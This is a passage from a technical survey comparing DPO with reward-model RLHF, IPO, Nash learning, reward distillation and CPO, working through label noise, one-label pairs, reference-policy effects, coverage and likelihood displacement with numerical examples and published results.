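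Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated labels from three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The explicit reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while DPO's implicit reward agreed on 67.4%. With unanimous labels and the corrected loss, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gap stayed at 22 points, so disagreement between the groups is unlikely to explain it.

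### Giving up the single reward

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. This model can represent a circle. Training becomes a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce answers that beat the other's while paying a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is its own best reply. Calandriello and colleagues state the condition for it, with $\tau$ as the weight of the penalty:

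$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p(y \succ \pi)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\pi$. In the circular example, the equilibrium without a penalty gives each answer a probability of one third, and no policy beats it in more than half of comparisons. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the equilibrium is about (0.41, 0.25, 0.34). C is more likely than under the reference policy because it beats A, that policy's most common answer.

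The policy appears on both sides of the equilibrium condition, so there is no closed-form target like the one behind DPO. In the simplest training method, self-play, the current policy generates pairs of answers and the preference model labels them. Self-play therefore needs a second network and sampling, which DPO avoids, but it does not need a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. Calandriello and colleagues prove that self-play has the same expected gradient as an online version of IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Online DPO generally has a different solution. With only two possible answers, for example, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if labellers are indifferent between them.

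Nash learning has a better worst case than the two routes. Its distortion is at most the square root of the bound above, which is 2.5 for $s = 5$, with or without a KL limit. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each labeller supplies one comparison. But Nash learning doesn't always give a better result. In the summary example, Nash learning without a penalty would always choose the medium summary, because that summary narrowly beats each of the others.

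The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to compare Nash learning with a method that can give different answers to different groups. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the group-based method. The group-based method requires each user's group memberships during training and in use.

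### When a correct ranking is enough

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend Bradley-Terry reward models by arguing that for many uses, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. One such use is generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from three assumptions: each answer has a fixed utility, each labeller adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference instead follows a standard normal distribution, an answer that is 1 point better wins 84.1% of comparisons instead of 73.1%, and a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair gives a utility difference of 1.67 instead of 1. The ranking is still right, but under a KL penalty the size of the difference also matters, so direct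 preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning would both move further from the reference policy than they should, by the same amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this defence. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The defence does not cover the circular preferences, which have no correct ranking, or the summaries, where groups disagree much more about short and long summaries than about medium ones.

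### A claimed bias in DPO alone

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent as soon as Bradley-Terry fails. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the true preference probabilities and those of the best Bradley-Terry model. According to Guo's Theorem 3.7, DPO falls short of the best policy by at least an amount proportional to $\gamma$, while RLHF falls short by at most an amount proportional to $\gamma^2$. The theorem assumes that the class of reward models contains one within a constant times $\gamma^2$ of the true reward. For a neural network, Guo requires a width of at least a constant times $n/\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of items compared.

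The argument doesn't hold if both routes use the same loss. Guo models the labels as a mixture in which a share $\gamma$ are coin flips. For two answers with rewards 1 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the better one wins $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 70.8\%$ of comparisons. DPO and an explicit reward model both fit a reward difference of 0.885 instead of 1, because 0.885 minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these labels. A large enough network can represent the true difference, but training with this loss moves it towards 0.885.

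How fast the two errors grow with $\gamma$ depends on the measure of quality, not on the route. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, both routes give the better answer a probability of 0.708, while the best policy gives it 0.731. Their expected reward is 0.023 lower than the best policy's, and doubling $\gamma$ doubles this loss. If quality is measured by reward minus KL penalty, the loss is only 0.0013, and doubling $\gamma$ roughly quadruples it.

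Guo also reports simulations with 500 items in which RLHF did better than DPO. At $\gamma = 0.1$, RLHF's expected reward rose from 0.831 to 0.886 as network width increased from 256 to 4,096, while DPO's rose only from 0.817 to 0.824. Since the two population losses have the same solution, the gap is more likely due to network capacity or differences in training.

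## Pairs that were compared only once, and a reference model that favours the worse answer

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets usually contain one label per pair of answers, or at most a few. One label cannot show how divided people are. If 80% of people would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and developers ask only one person, answer 1's observed win rate is either 100% or 0%. The data then look free of noise, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no best-fitting reward.

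Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent when the reference policy strongly favours the worse answer, but their proof depends on noise-free labels.

### A loss without a minimum

Suppose a prompt has two answers and a single label, which favours answer 1. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the fitted reward difference grows but never reaches zero, so a larger difference always fits better. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the best-fitting difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win rate. This difference is infinite when $p$ is 1, as it is here.

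DPO applies the same loss to the implicit reward. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one half, an implicit reward difference of $d$ leaves the rejected answer with a probability of $\sigma(-d/\beta)$:

| Implicit reward difference | Loss | Rejected answer, β = 0.1 | Rejected answer, β = 1 | Rejected answer, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
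| 10 | 0.00005 | below $10^{-43}$ | 0.00005 | 0.269 |
| 100 | below $10^{-43}$ | below $10^{-43}$ | below $10^{-43}$ | 0.00005 |

A larger $\beta$ slows the decline, but the rejected answer's probability still goes to zero. Fisch and colleagues prove this for every $\beta$ above zero, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. If the one person asked was among the 20% who prefer answer 2, DPO drives the better answer's probability to zero instead.

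Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulation with three answers, A, B and C. Each pair had one label: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained policies for 18,000 steps with several penalty weights. At every weight, DPO converged to a policy that always gives answer A.

The preferred answer can also lose probability. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can fall towards zero while answers outside the data become more likely. *C2-DPO* describes a fall in both as typical of DPO in practice.

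One label per pair causes this divergence only if the model can fit every label. Suppose a model must give 100 pairs the same reward difference, and the label favours the first answer in 80 of them. The best-fitting difference is then $\log 4 \approx 1.386$, which is finite. Fisch and colleagues argue that real policies are closer to the divergent case because they have billions of parameters, far more than there are preference pairs.

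### Why an explicit reward model may stay finite

In theory, the two-stage route has the same problem. An explicit reward model trained on one label also fits best with an infinite reward difference. That difference overrides any KL penalty, so the best policy for that reward gives the rejected answer zero probability.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model is underfitted. Developers regularise it to keep it from fitting the labels too closely, so its rewards remain finite. If the fitted reward difference is 3 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the best policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.953 with $\beta = 1$, 0.731 with $\beta = 3$ and 0.574 with $\beta = 10$. The KL penalty works again, so developers can use $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues believe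 DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

But a DPO run that stops at an implicit reward difference of 3 produces the same three probabilities. The protection therefore comes from limiting the fit, which developers can do with either route, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping helps DPO too. The two-stage route makes this easier because developers can stop reward modelling when accuracy on held-out pairs is highest, then run reinforcement learning to convergence with any $\beta$ they choose. In DPO, fitting the labels and moving the policy are one process, so stopping early limits both.

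This makes the argument a claim about how people usually train reward models, and the authors don't measure how underfitted those models are. Kong and colleagues make the related point in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that constraints on optimisation can obscure DPO's link to RLHF with an optimal reward.

### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which removes the infinite target from the loss itself. Instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, the policy maximises its average probability of beating answers from the policy that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. A win probability can't exceed 1, so there is a limit to how much penalty it can outweigh. The resulting loss needs no reward model:

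$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log \kappa_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\kappa_\theta$ is the factor by which training has raised the preferred answer's odds against the other answer, relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss keeps falling as this factor grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest when the factor's logarithm equals $1/(2\tau)$ and rises equally on either side. With one label and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.993 for $\tau = 0.1$, 0.622 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.512 for $\tau = 10$. In the three-answer simulation, the exact IPO solution for $\tau = 1$ and a uniform reference policy is (0.448, 0.321, 0.230), whereas DPO gives (1, 0, 0).

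The tradeoff is that IPO is no longer equivalent to RLHF. Suppose that, with unlimited labels, the better of two answers wins 73.1% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. RLHF and DPO with $\beta = 1$ raise the log-odds of the better answer by 1, while IPO with $\tau = 1$ raises them by only 0.231. Setting $\tau = 0.231$ makes the methods agree on this pair. But on a prompt where the reward difference is 3, IPO would then raise the log-odds by 1.96 instead of 3, because win rates level off as reward differences grow.

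Fisch and colleagues also show that adding a label in favour of an answer can make IPO raise that answer's log-odds by less. Suppose the data contain only two labels, A over B and B over C. With $\tau = 1$, IPO raises the log-odds of A against C by 1. Adding a third label, A over C, reduces the increase to 0.667. This happens because IPO assigns the same target to every labelled pair, and the first two labels had already pushed A and C further apart than that target.

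### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues' own remedy keeps the explicit reward model but drops reinforcement learning. Developers first train a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs and use it to score both answers in every pair. They then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in those scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

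Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the reward model scores answer 1 3 points higher than answer 2, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward difference is exactly 3, so the target is finite. The reward model scores the answers once, before policy training, and the policy never has to generate an answer.

Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible answers, the policy that minimises the distillation loss is also the best policy for the KL-penalised RLHF objective with the same reward. This holds even if the reward does not come from a Bradley-Terry model. IPO is the special case of distillation in which the preferred answer scores 1 and the other scores 0.

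The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model, trained on human labels, relabelled the pairs and later scored the results. Each training set contained 30,000 relabelled pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80% across the sets. When that share was 50% or less, every method that used distillation earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and the best results generally came from combining an ensemble of five reward models, trained on data with different length biases, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When the share was above 60%, distilling a single reward model worked best.

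On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the authors did not skew, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO beat the starting policy in 64.2% of comparisons, the single distilled model beat it in 65.6%, and the ensemble beat it in 65.8%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the single distilled model won 48.2%, lost 48.2% and tied the rest.

These results support using explicit reward models on skewed data, but they are weak evidence that infinite rewards were DPO's problem. The authors tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and selected models on validation data, so DPO was partly protected from its worst solutions. They also tested DPO with an added penalty that gives it a finite optimum in their analysis, but it did no better than distillation. The reward models went through the training pairs about six times and the policies about five, so a shorter run does not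 explain the reward models' advantage. More likely, their scores contained less of the noise in individual labels.

### The claim that equivalence depends on the reference policy

Yang and colleagues start from the logarithm of the ratio between a policy's probabilities for the preferred and the other answer:

$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

It is positive if the policy ranks the preferred answer first. Writing $\Delta r$ for the true reward difference, the best policy under RLHF satisfies

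$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Their Assumption 3.1 is that $\delta_{\pi^*} > 0$ for every pair in the data, meaning the best policy always favours the preferred answer. By Proposition 3.2, this requires $\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$. If the reference policy favours the worse answer by more than $\Delta r/\beta$, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and the best policy favours the worse answer too.

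Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair. When it fails, according to the authors, RLHF still converges to $\pi^*$, while DPO only increases the preferred answer's advantage relative to the reference policy. Policies with $\delta_{\text{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0$, which they call the "undesirable solution space", have a lower DPO loss on the pair than the reference policy but still favour the worse answer.

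Two answers are enough to test the theorem. Suppose the reference policy gives answer 1 probability 0.1 and answer 2 probability 0.9, answer 1's reward is 1 point higher, and $\beta = 1$. Then $\delta_{\text{ref}} = \log(0.1/0.9) = -2.197$, which is below $-1$, so the assumption fails.

Under RLHF, the best probability for answer 1 is $0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232$. With unlimited labels, answer 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons, and the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1. The odds of answer 1 must therefore rise by a factor of $e$, from 1/9 to 0.302, which gives the same probability as RLHF even though the assumption fails.

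The table adds the DPO loss for labels that all favour answer 1:

| Probability of answer 1 | Reward minus KL penalty (higher is better) | DPO loss, answer 1 wins 73.1% of labels | DPO loss, answer 1 wins every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (reference) | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.232 | 0.159 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0.500 | −0.011 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| 0.900 | −0.858 | 1.194 | 0.012 |

With realistic label frequencies, the best policy lies inside the "undesirable" space, and leaving it makes the policy worse by both measures. The DPO loss keeps falling beyond 0.232 only when the labels are one-sided.

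### Where the proof goes wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary in Appendix D.3 of their paper. They start with $\pi^*$ and a pair that violates the condition, raise the probability of the preferred answer slightly, and lower that of the other. They show that this reduces the DPO loss and conclude that $\pi^*$ does not minimise it.

That calculation includes only the loss term for labels in which the better answer wins. In the example, answer 2 wins in 26.9% of labels, and those labels become less likely when answer 1 gains probability. Raising $\delta_\pi$ by 0.2 from its optimal value reduces the one-sided loss from 0.313 to 0.263, consistent with the proof, but increases the loss with both kinds of label from 0.582 to 0.586.

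The calculation doesn't use the violated condition either. With one-sided labels, the same small change lowers the loss for any reference policy, including one that already favours the better answer. For a reference of (0.5, 0.5), RLHF gives answer 1 a probability of 0.731, while one-sided DPO pushes it towards 1. If the argument were sufficient, it would show that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem, where the labels are assumed to match the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

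Other parts of the appendix support this reading. Yang and colleagues concede at its start that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and they place DPO's optimum at $\delta = \infty$, which is the solution for pairs with a single label. Later, when they derive the properties of their own method, they give DPO's optimum as $\delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, the same as RLHF's.

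So the theorem's "if and only if" claim about the two objectives is wrong. The divergence it describes comes from one-sided labels and can occur with any reference policy.

### A shared optimum that ranks the worse answer first

The claim is partly correct, because the policy that both routes lead to can favour the worse answer. In the example, it gives that answer a probability of 0.768. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has this property too, but regard it there as the correct trade-off between reward and KL penalty. DPO makes the same trade-off. Lowering $\beta$ changes it for both routes, and in the example any $\beta$ below 0.455 makes them rank answer 1 first.

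Wills and colleagues also distinguish between predicting a preference correctly and ranking the preferred answer first. DPO's predicted preference for a pair depends on how training has changed the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can be correct even when the policy still gives the worse answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds that even perfect optimisation on true preference data can leave some pairs in the wrong order. Many trained models had ranking accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points below that ideal.

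Slow training explains part of such a gap. DPO's gradient weight for a pair starts at one half, no matter how bad the reference policy is. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the weight has fallen to 0.1 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Yang and colleagues are right that this slows the correction of pairs the reference policy ranks wrongly, although the weight never reaches zero.

The effect can be much stronger for longer answers. On the preference data that Yang and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. For a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -46.69$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.009 before the ranking flips, and by then the gradient weight is also about 0.009. This fits the finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking.

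Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs in this dataset violate their assumption. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was 0.20, so the average reward difference was only 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference that small means the better answer wins just 50.5% of comparisons. The reward scores were probably on a different scale from the one Bradley-Terry assumes, and larger differences would give fewer violations. A reference policy can also give a better answer a lower probability simply because it is longer, since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

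### Constrained preference optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for ranking preferred answers first. The DPO-style loss they derive from it demands an extra margin $m$ from each pair. With $\delta_\theta$ for the policy in training, the loss for one pair is

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\,m - \beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})}\Big), \qquad m = \frac{\gamma}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{\gamma}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

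With $\gamma = 0$ this is DPO. A larger $\gamma$ requires a larger margin, especially when the reference policy gives one of the answers a low probability. Theorem 4.9 guarantees that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal policy favour every preferred answer.

For the two-answer example, the theorem's threshold is $\gamma = 0.108$, which again assumes that every label favours the better answer. If 26.9% of the labels favour answer 2, the loss also applies a margin to those labels, and the best policy at the threshold gives answer 1 a probability of only 0.405. The best policy ranks answer 1 first only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.146.

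The formula is also hard to apply literally to long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.6, the whole answer's probability is about $10^{-44}$. With the authors' choice of $\gamma = 0.25$, the margin would exceed $10^{43}$ and the gradient weight would stay at practically 1 throughout training. A usable implementation needs some rescaling, and the results may depend on which rescaling is used.

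CPO did somewhat better than DPO on chat benchmarks when both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, CPO won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO 24.60%. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 26.57% and 25.09%. The gap was larger on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, where CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. SimPO, which has no reference policy, scored 30.0% there, and its 90% confidence interval overlapped with CPO's.

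Yang and colleagues also made the reference policy worse on purpose by first training it to imitate rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs:

| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the assumption | DPO, length-corrected win rate | CPO, length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
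| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO's advantage of 8 to 12 points suggests that it copes better with a poor starting model. It is unclear how much the poor starting model hurt DPO's performance, because the authors changed the judge for this experiment and do not report the new judge's score for DPO with the original reference policy. They also tried DPO with every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ set to zero, which reached a length-corrected win rate of 23.86%, against 33.97% for CPO with the original reference policy and the same judge. Removing the negative values alone therefore does not reproduce CPO's gains. None of these experiments includes a policy trained with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning, so they do not test whether DPO and RLHF diverge.

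## Answers that no comparison covers

The proofs of equivalence assume that the comparisons link every pair of answers, either directly or through other answers. Real preference data fall well short of this, because a prompt has far more possible answers than anyone could label. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and labellers compare answers 1 and 2 an unlimited number of times but never see answer 3. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, $\beta$ is 1, and answer 1's reward is 1 point higher than answer 2's.

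### Two unknown probabilities and one constraint

The DPO loss is lowest when answer 1 is $e$ times as likely as answer 2. Many policies satisfy this condition, and they all have the same loss of 0.582. The table compares three of them, with the rewards of answers 1 and 2 set to 1 and 0:

| Policy | KL from reference | Reward minus KL if answer 3's reward is 0 | Reward minus KL if answer 3's reward is 1 |
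|---|---|---|---|
| (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) | 0.123 | 0.453 | 0.665 |
| (0.422, 0.155, 0.422) | 0.081 | 0.341 | 0.763 |
| (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) | 1.037 | −1.029 | −0.039 |

*C2-DPO* describes the problem as having two probabilities to learn but only one constraint from the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination.

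In the two-stage route, the labels don't determine answer 3's reward either. But if the reward model can only give scores between 0 and 1, it must score answer 1 at 1, answer 2 at 0, and answer 3 anywhere from 0 to 1. The best policy then gives answer 3 a probability between 0.212 and 0.422. The KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own samples, so it applies to answer 3 even though no comparison includes it. The policy in the last row would be optimal only if the reward model scored answer 3 at 5.91.

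This protection depends on a tight bound and a large $\beta$. If scores can go up to 2, answer 3's probability can reach 0.665, or 0.99995 if $\beta$ is also 0.1. DPO can have the same protection if developers allow only policies whose implicit rewards differ by at most 1, which also keeps answer 3's probability from exceeding 0.422.

DPO also does not have to end up at the worst of its solutions. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, gradient descent from the reference policy raises answer 1's score by 0.5, lowers answer 2's by 0.5 and stops at probabilities of (0.506, 0.186, 0.307). An explicit reward model with one number per answer, each starting at zero, leads to the same policy. The risk of reaching a bad solution is greater in a neural network, because the answers share parameters and training on answers 1 and 2 also changes answer 3.

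### The coverage theorems

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs broader coverage than the two-stage route. They call coverage global if no policy can make any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy does:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

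Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, with a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$ no larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. The theorems assume that the reference policy generated the preference pairs and that the learned reward has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that policy's answers.

- With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best reward minus penalty by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
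- Without global coverage, some policy that meets the error condition has an objective value of minus infinity.
- If the explicit reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the two-stage policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage is then enough, and the shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The counterexample for DPO has a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0). With $\beta = 1$, suppose the implicit rewards of answers 1 and 2 are both 0.1 too low. The average squared error is only 0.01, and the difference between the two rewards is correct. But each of them has $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ times its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to answer 3. The reference policy never gives that answer, so the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference policy is infinite.

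Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage route also fails on this example if the reward model can give answer 3 an unlimited score. They argue that a bound is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. They also prove that DPO has the same guarantee as the two-stage route if developers limit it to policies within the same KL divergence. The theorems therefore compare a bounded reward model with an unbounded implicit reward.

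Real language models technically have global coverage, since they give every answer a nonzero probability. But a single answer with a probability of $10^{-44}$ makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{44}$, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The local constant can also be very large, because a modest KL divergence still allows a huge increase in the probability of a rare answer.

In the three-answer case, the reference policy covers answer 3 but the preference pairs do not. A bounded reward model still limits the KL divergence, but its score for answer 3 can be wrong. If it scores answer 3 at 1 and the true reward is 0, the policy loses 0.112 compared with the best policy.

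*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that every policy the two-stage route can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that the two-stage route cannot produce every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In its counterexample, the reference policy gives three answers probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only label ranks answer 1 above answer 2. DPO can produce (0.1, 0, 0.9), while PPO produces (1, 0, 0).

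Xu and colleagues don't limit the reward model's scores. The two-stage route avoids answer 3 only because the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a million, a high enough score for answer 3 would lead to essentially the same policy as DPO's. When rewards are unrestricted and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, policies and classes of rewards match one to one, so the two methods have the same set of solutions.

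Their simulation is more informative about practice. It used small neural networks, eight prompts and eight answers, with only some pairs labelled. Both DPO and the explicit reward model overrated some unseen answers. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers unlikely.

DPO's solution and explicit reward models both depend on the distribution of answers in the data. Any difference between the policies that DPO and RLHF produce therefore has to come from how DPO's implicit reward model and the explicit one generalise to other answers, or from how the policy is kept near the reference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead concludes that the two methods may converge to very different policies because DPO's solution depends on that distribution.

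### When both answers in a pair become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement can even be the right result. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features, in which answer 2 lies halfway between answers 1 and 3, so comparisons of answers 1 and 2 are enough to infer answer 3's reward. Suppose the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published example reverses this order, which makes answer 1 the best and defeats the example's purpose.) With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives answer 3 a probability of 0.989, so answers 1 and 2 lose almost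 all of theirs. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features, both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred answers less likely and the best unseen answer more likely.

When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers without any information about their quality. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy would lower that average, as in the three-answer case, so the increase probably depends on the optimiser or the starting policy.

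Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the way a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, and the inner product of the two gives the token's score, from which the model computes its probability. For a pair of single-token answers, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The log-probability of any other token then changes at a rate proportional to

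$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens.

For example, suppose the preferred answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and their vectors differ in only one coordinate. That coordinate is −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never" by increasing the hidden embedding's value in this coordinate, which also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. If the starting probabilities are 0.80 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", an increase of 0.5 changes them to 0.50, 0.04 and 0.46. The DPO loss falls because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8 to 13, but "Yes" is now almost as likely as "No".

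Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because most of the lost probability moved to variants such as "yes".

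For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, and high scores are more common when the rejected answer is longer. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict how much it fell.

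Kim and colleagues found that a single DPO update also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, and they suggest that such spillover between pairs may contribute to displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the logarithm in the loss. Lowering a rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the loss as much as raising a preferred answer's from 0.4 to 0.8, so training can concentrate on the rejected answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct.

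### A safety experiment that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model preferred refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to the other.

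On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar. The models were not also being trained to be helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and made refusals more common than before training. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which rewards the model for imitating preferred answers, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less.

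The experiment did not include PPO. An explicit reward model could penalise harmful answers once the policy started to produce them, but it may not learn to score them below refusals if its training labels mostly compare two refusals.

### Which policy offline methods can reach

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) study which policy DPO, IPO and similar methods can approach when they train only on a fixed dataset. Their benchmark is a policy that minimises the expected loss separately for every prompt and pair of answers. If labellers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class contains the benchmark policy, DPO's benchmark is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward. For general preferences, such as circular ones, the benchmark need not be the Nash equilibrium.

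They prove that a policy with a nearly minimal loss is close to the benchmark if the data cover the benchmark's answers. The guarantee weakens as coverage worsens and as the loss flattens. They also assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, which rules out Song and colleagues' counterexample. The coverage condition fails in the three-answer case because the benchmark gives answer 3 a substantial probability, but the data contain no information about that answer.

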